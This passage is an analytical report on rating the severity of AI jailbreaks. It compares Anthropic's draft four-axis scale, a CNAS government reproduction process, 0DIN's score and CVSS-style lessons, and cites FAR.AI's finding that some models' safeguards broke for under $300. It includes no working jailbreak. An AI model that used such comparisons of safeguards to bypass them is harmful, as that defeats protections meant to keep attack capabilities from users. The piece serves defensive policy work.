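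The discoverability axis could work against careful reporters, because a jailbreak scores lower if they keep it confidential than if they publish it, and a lower score may give the developer less reason to hurry. The lower score reasonably describes today's risk, since fewer people know the technique. But someone else may find it independently, and the developer won't necessarily notice.

The rule against lowering a level is meant to limit a grader's discretion, but it offers little protection if the developer also assigns the axis scores. In the Fable 5 dispute, the rating would have depended almost entirely on the score for capability gain. Anthropic's test results imply a score of 0, and therefore CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. An official who suspected that weaker models found the vulnerabilities much less often could have given a higher score, and the other three axes would then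 have counted too. The scale would at least have narrowed the dispute to a question both sides could test, provided they agreed on the prompts and the number of attempts.

### How a rating can fall without a fix

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this by imagining a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell at two different times. Log4Shell is a very serious vulnerability in widely used logging software, and it became public in December 2021.

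Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would rate as severe, because it would give an attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere. Today the same model behavior rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is 0.

A CJS level therefore means little without its date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. The rule against lowering a level evidently applies only within one assessment, because a later assessment can start afresh in the example. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for whole models, noting that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice.

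A moving baseline is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, but awkward when it includes other companies' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's July test of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If a jailbroken Grok counts as a widely available tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help has no capability gain.

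By this reasoning, if two companies release models with the same dangerous new ability and attackers jailbreak both, each company could cite the other's model and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers have gained an ability that neither company meant to give them. Anthropic's definition includes comparable public resources but leaves open whether a model that must first be jailbroken is one of them.

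A rival score from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, treats other models in nearly the opposite way. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreak tactics from 0 to 10 and counts a tactic as more severe if it breaks more models. That suits someone concerned about the whole industry. But a jailbreak that affects several services can still be considered low severity. CERT/CC's April 2025 note described jailbreaks that worked on up to eight services as "of low severity on their own".

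### Where reliability enters the scale

None of the four axis definitions requires a success rate, a number of attempts or a model snapshot. Reliability still affects the result, but its effects partly conflict.

It most directly affects ease of weaponisation. Anthropic's first outline of the scale, on 30 June, gave low scores to jailbreaks that need many retries and high scores to those that work on the first or second try. The invented input that worked three times out of ten has a 51% chance of working within two tries if its true success rate is 30%. But three successes in ten attempts are compatible with true rates from 7% to 65%, which give a 14% to 88% chance of success within two tries, so two honest graders could put the same report at opposite ends of the axis.

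The axis is also supposed to measure human effort, but retries may take almost none, because an attacker can write a short program that resends an input automatically. It is therefore unclear whether an input that works one time in a hundred should score low or high. A grader would need to know not only the success rate but also whether the provider bans accounts after repeated refusals.

Unreliable *outputs* lower a different score, the capability gain. If a technique produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, Anthropic reduces this score because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. Two jailbreaks with the same 10% success rate can therefore be rated differently. In ten attempts, one might produce a working exploit and nine refusals, which anybody can recognise. The other might produce ten plausible exploits, of which nine fail. The second is less useful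 to a novice, although a program that tests the exploits automatically would remove much of the difference.

Finally, a grader may raise the level because of a single output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Here Anthropic agrees with those who think one success is enough. An attacker who has the vulnerability doesn't need the jailbreak to work again.

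Omitting the model version causes a separate problem. Amazon's technique could get past Fable 5's safeguards on 11 June, but since 1 July it has failed more than 99% of the time against a product with the same name. Its ease of weaponisation must have fallen sharply, so a rating labelled only "Claude Fable 5" could be right for one date and wrong for the other. Graders could solve most of this by attaching the counts, the date and the state of the classifiers to each score.

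### A government process for reproducing attacks

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its scale. Both have four axes, but the CNAS proposal puts more weight on who does the testing.

| What the grader asks | CNAS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the output, given what is already available? | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Universality | Breadth |
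| How many people can obtain or reproduce it? | Diffusion | Discoverability, ease of weaponisation |
| Does it work beyond a single exchange? | Depth | No separate axis |

CNAS's universality criterion covers multiple fields, so a jailbreak that works for both cyberattacks and biological weapons ranks above one that works only for cyberattacks. Anthropic's breadth criterion counts only offensive cyber tasks.

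Depth describes whether a jailbreak works for only one question or throughout a conversation or a long agent task. If a jailbreak succeeds on 90% of single exchanges, and an agent needs 20 successes in a row with no retries, the whole task succeeds only about 12% of the time. Extending a jailbreak to longer tasks also takes attackers time. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agent tasks.

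Under the proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would run a standing process to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and assess its severity. The government would choose a response only after this assessment. The response could range from a patch to identity checks or the withdrawal of public access. The agencies would also meet model providers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

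Testing variants is better than rerunning the reported input, because a developer can block the exact text and leave the weakness in place, as the GPT-3.5 prompts of 2023 showed. Trying the attack on other models would also have addressed the central question about Fable 5, and someone other than Anthropic would have done the comparison.

The testing need not have taken long. The testers would have needed 59 attempts per model for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true success rate was 5% or more. That comes to 531 attempts for Fable 5 and the eight other models that Anthropic names. Checking whether the outputs were useful would probably have taken longer than producing them. But CNAS doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what success rate counts as reproducing an attack, so its process could end in the same disagreement about what a few refusals mean.

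CNAS would also let the agencies authorise public disclosure. That could prevent a dangerous prompt from spreading, but it would leave outsiders dependent on the government's word, as they now depend on the developer's. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report a related case in *AISN #79*, in which the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but is not releasing it publicly.

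### Lessons from software severity scores

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says a common scale for jailbreaks would be useful but warns against repeating the way organisations used CVSS. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS score, which did not show whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, whether the affected machine was exposed to the internet, or what the machine was for. The newsletter cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

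The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

Anthropic's draft avoids part of the problem because two of its axes concern how soon attackers could use a jailbreak, but none covers whether anyone is using it. Active use appears only in Anthropic's example of the most severe class, a jailbreak already doing devastating damage to power grids or banks. In such a case, the company promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need data on real attacks, and for hosted models most of that data is in the providers' logs.

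The same jailbreak can also have very different consequences from one product to another. A customer-service chatbot that discusses hacking is embarrassing, while an agent that controls a company's servers could carry out an attack. Resilient Cyber wants severity ratings to account for what the model can reach and do without approval. It expects that most organisations won't make this adjustment themselves, because few did with CVSS.

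Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale used to rate their products' failures. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but AI companies do have the conflict of interest it describes. An independent owner wouldn't remove that conflict entirely, because someone still has to measure the capability gain in each case, and the developer has the best access to the model.

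Anthropic still called its scale an early draft in late November. By then the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a jailbreak rating in the style of CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Forum's rating considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These resemble three of Anthropic's axes, but that doesn't establish that the rating is a revision of Anthropic's July draft. Until it is clear how the two relate, anyone who quotes a severity score should name the scale, its version and the date.
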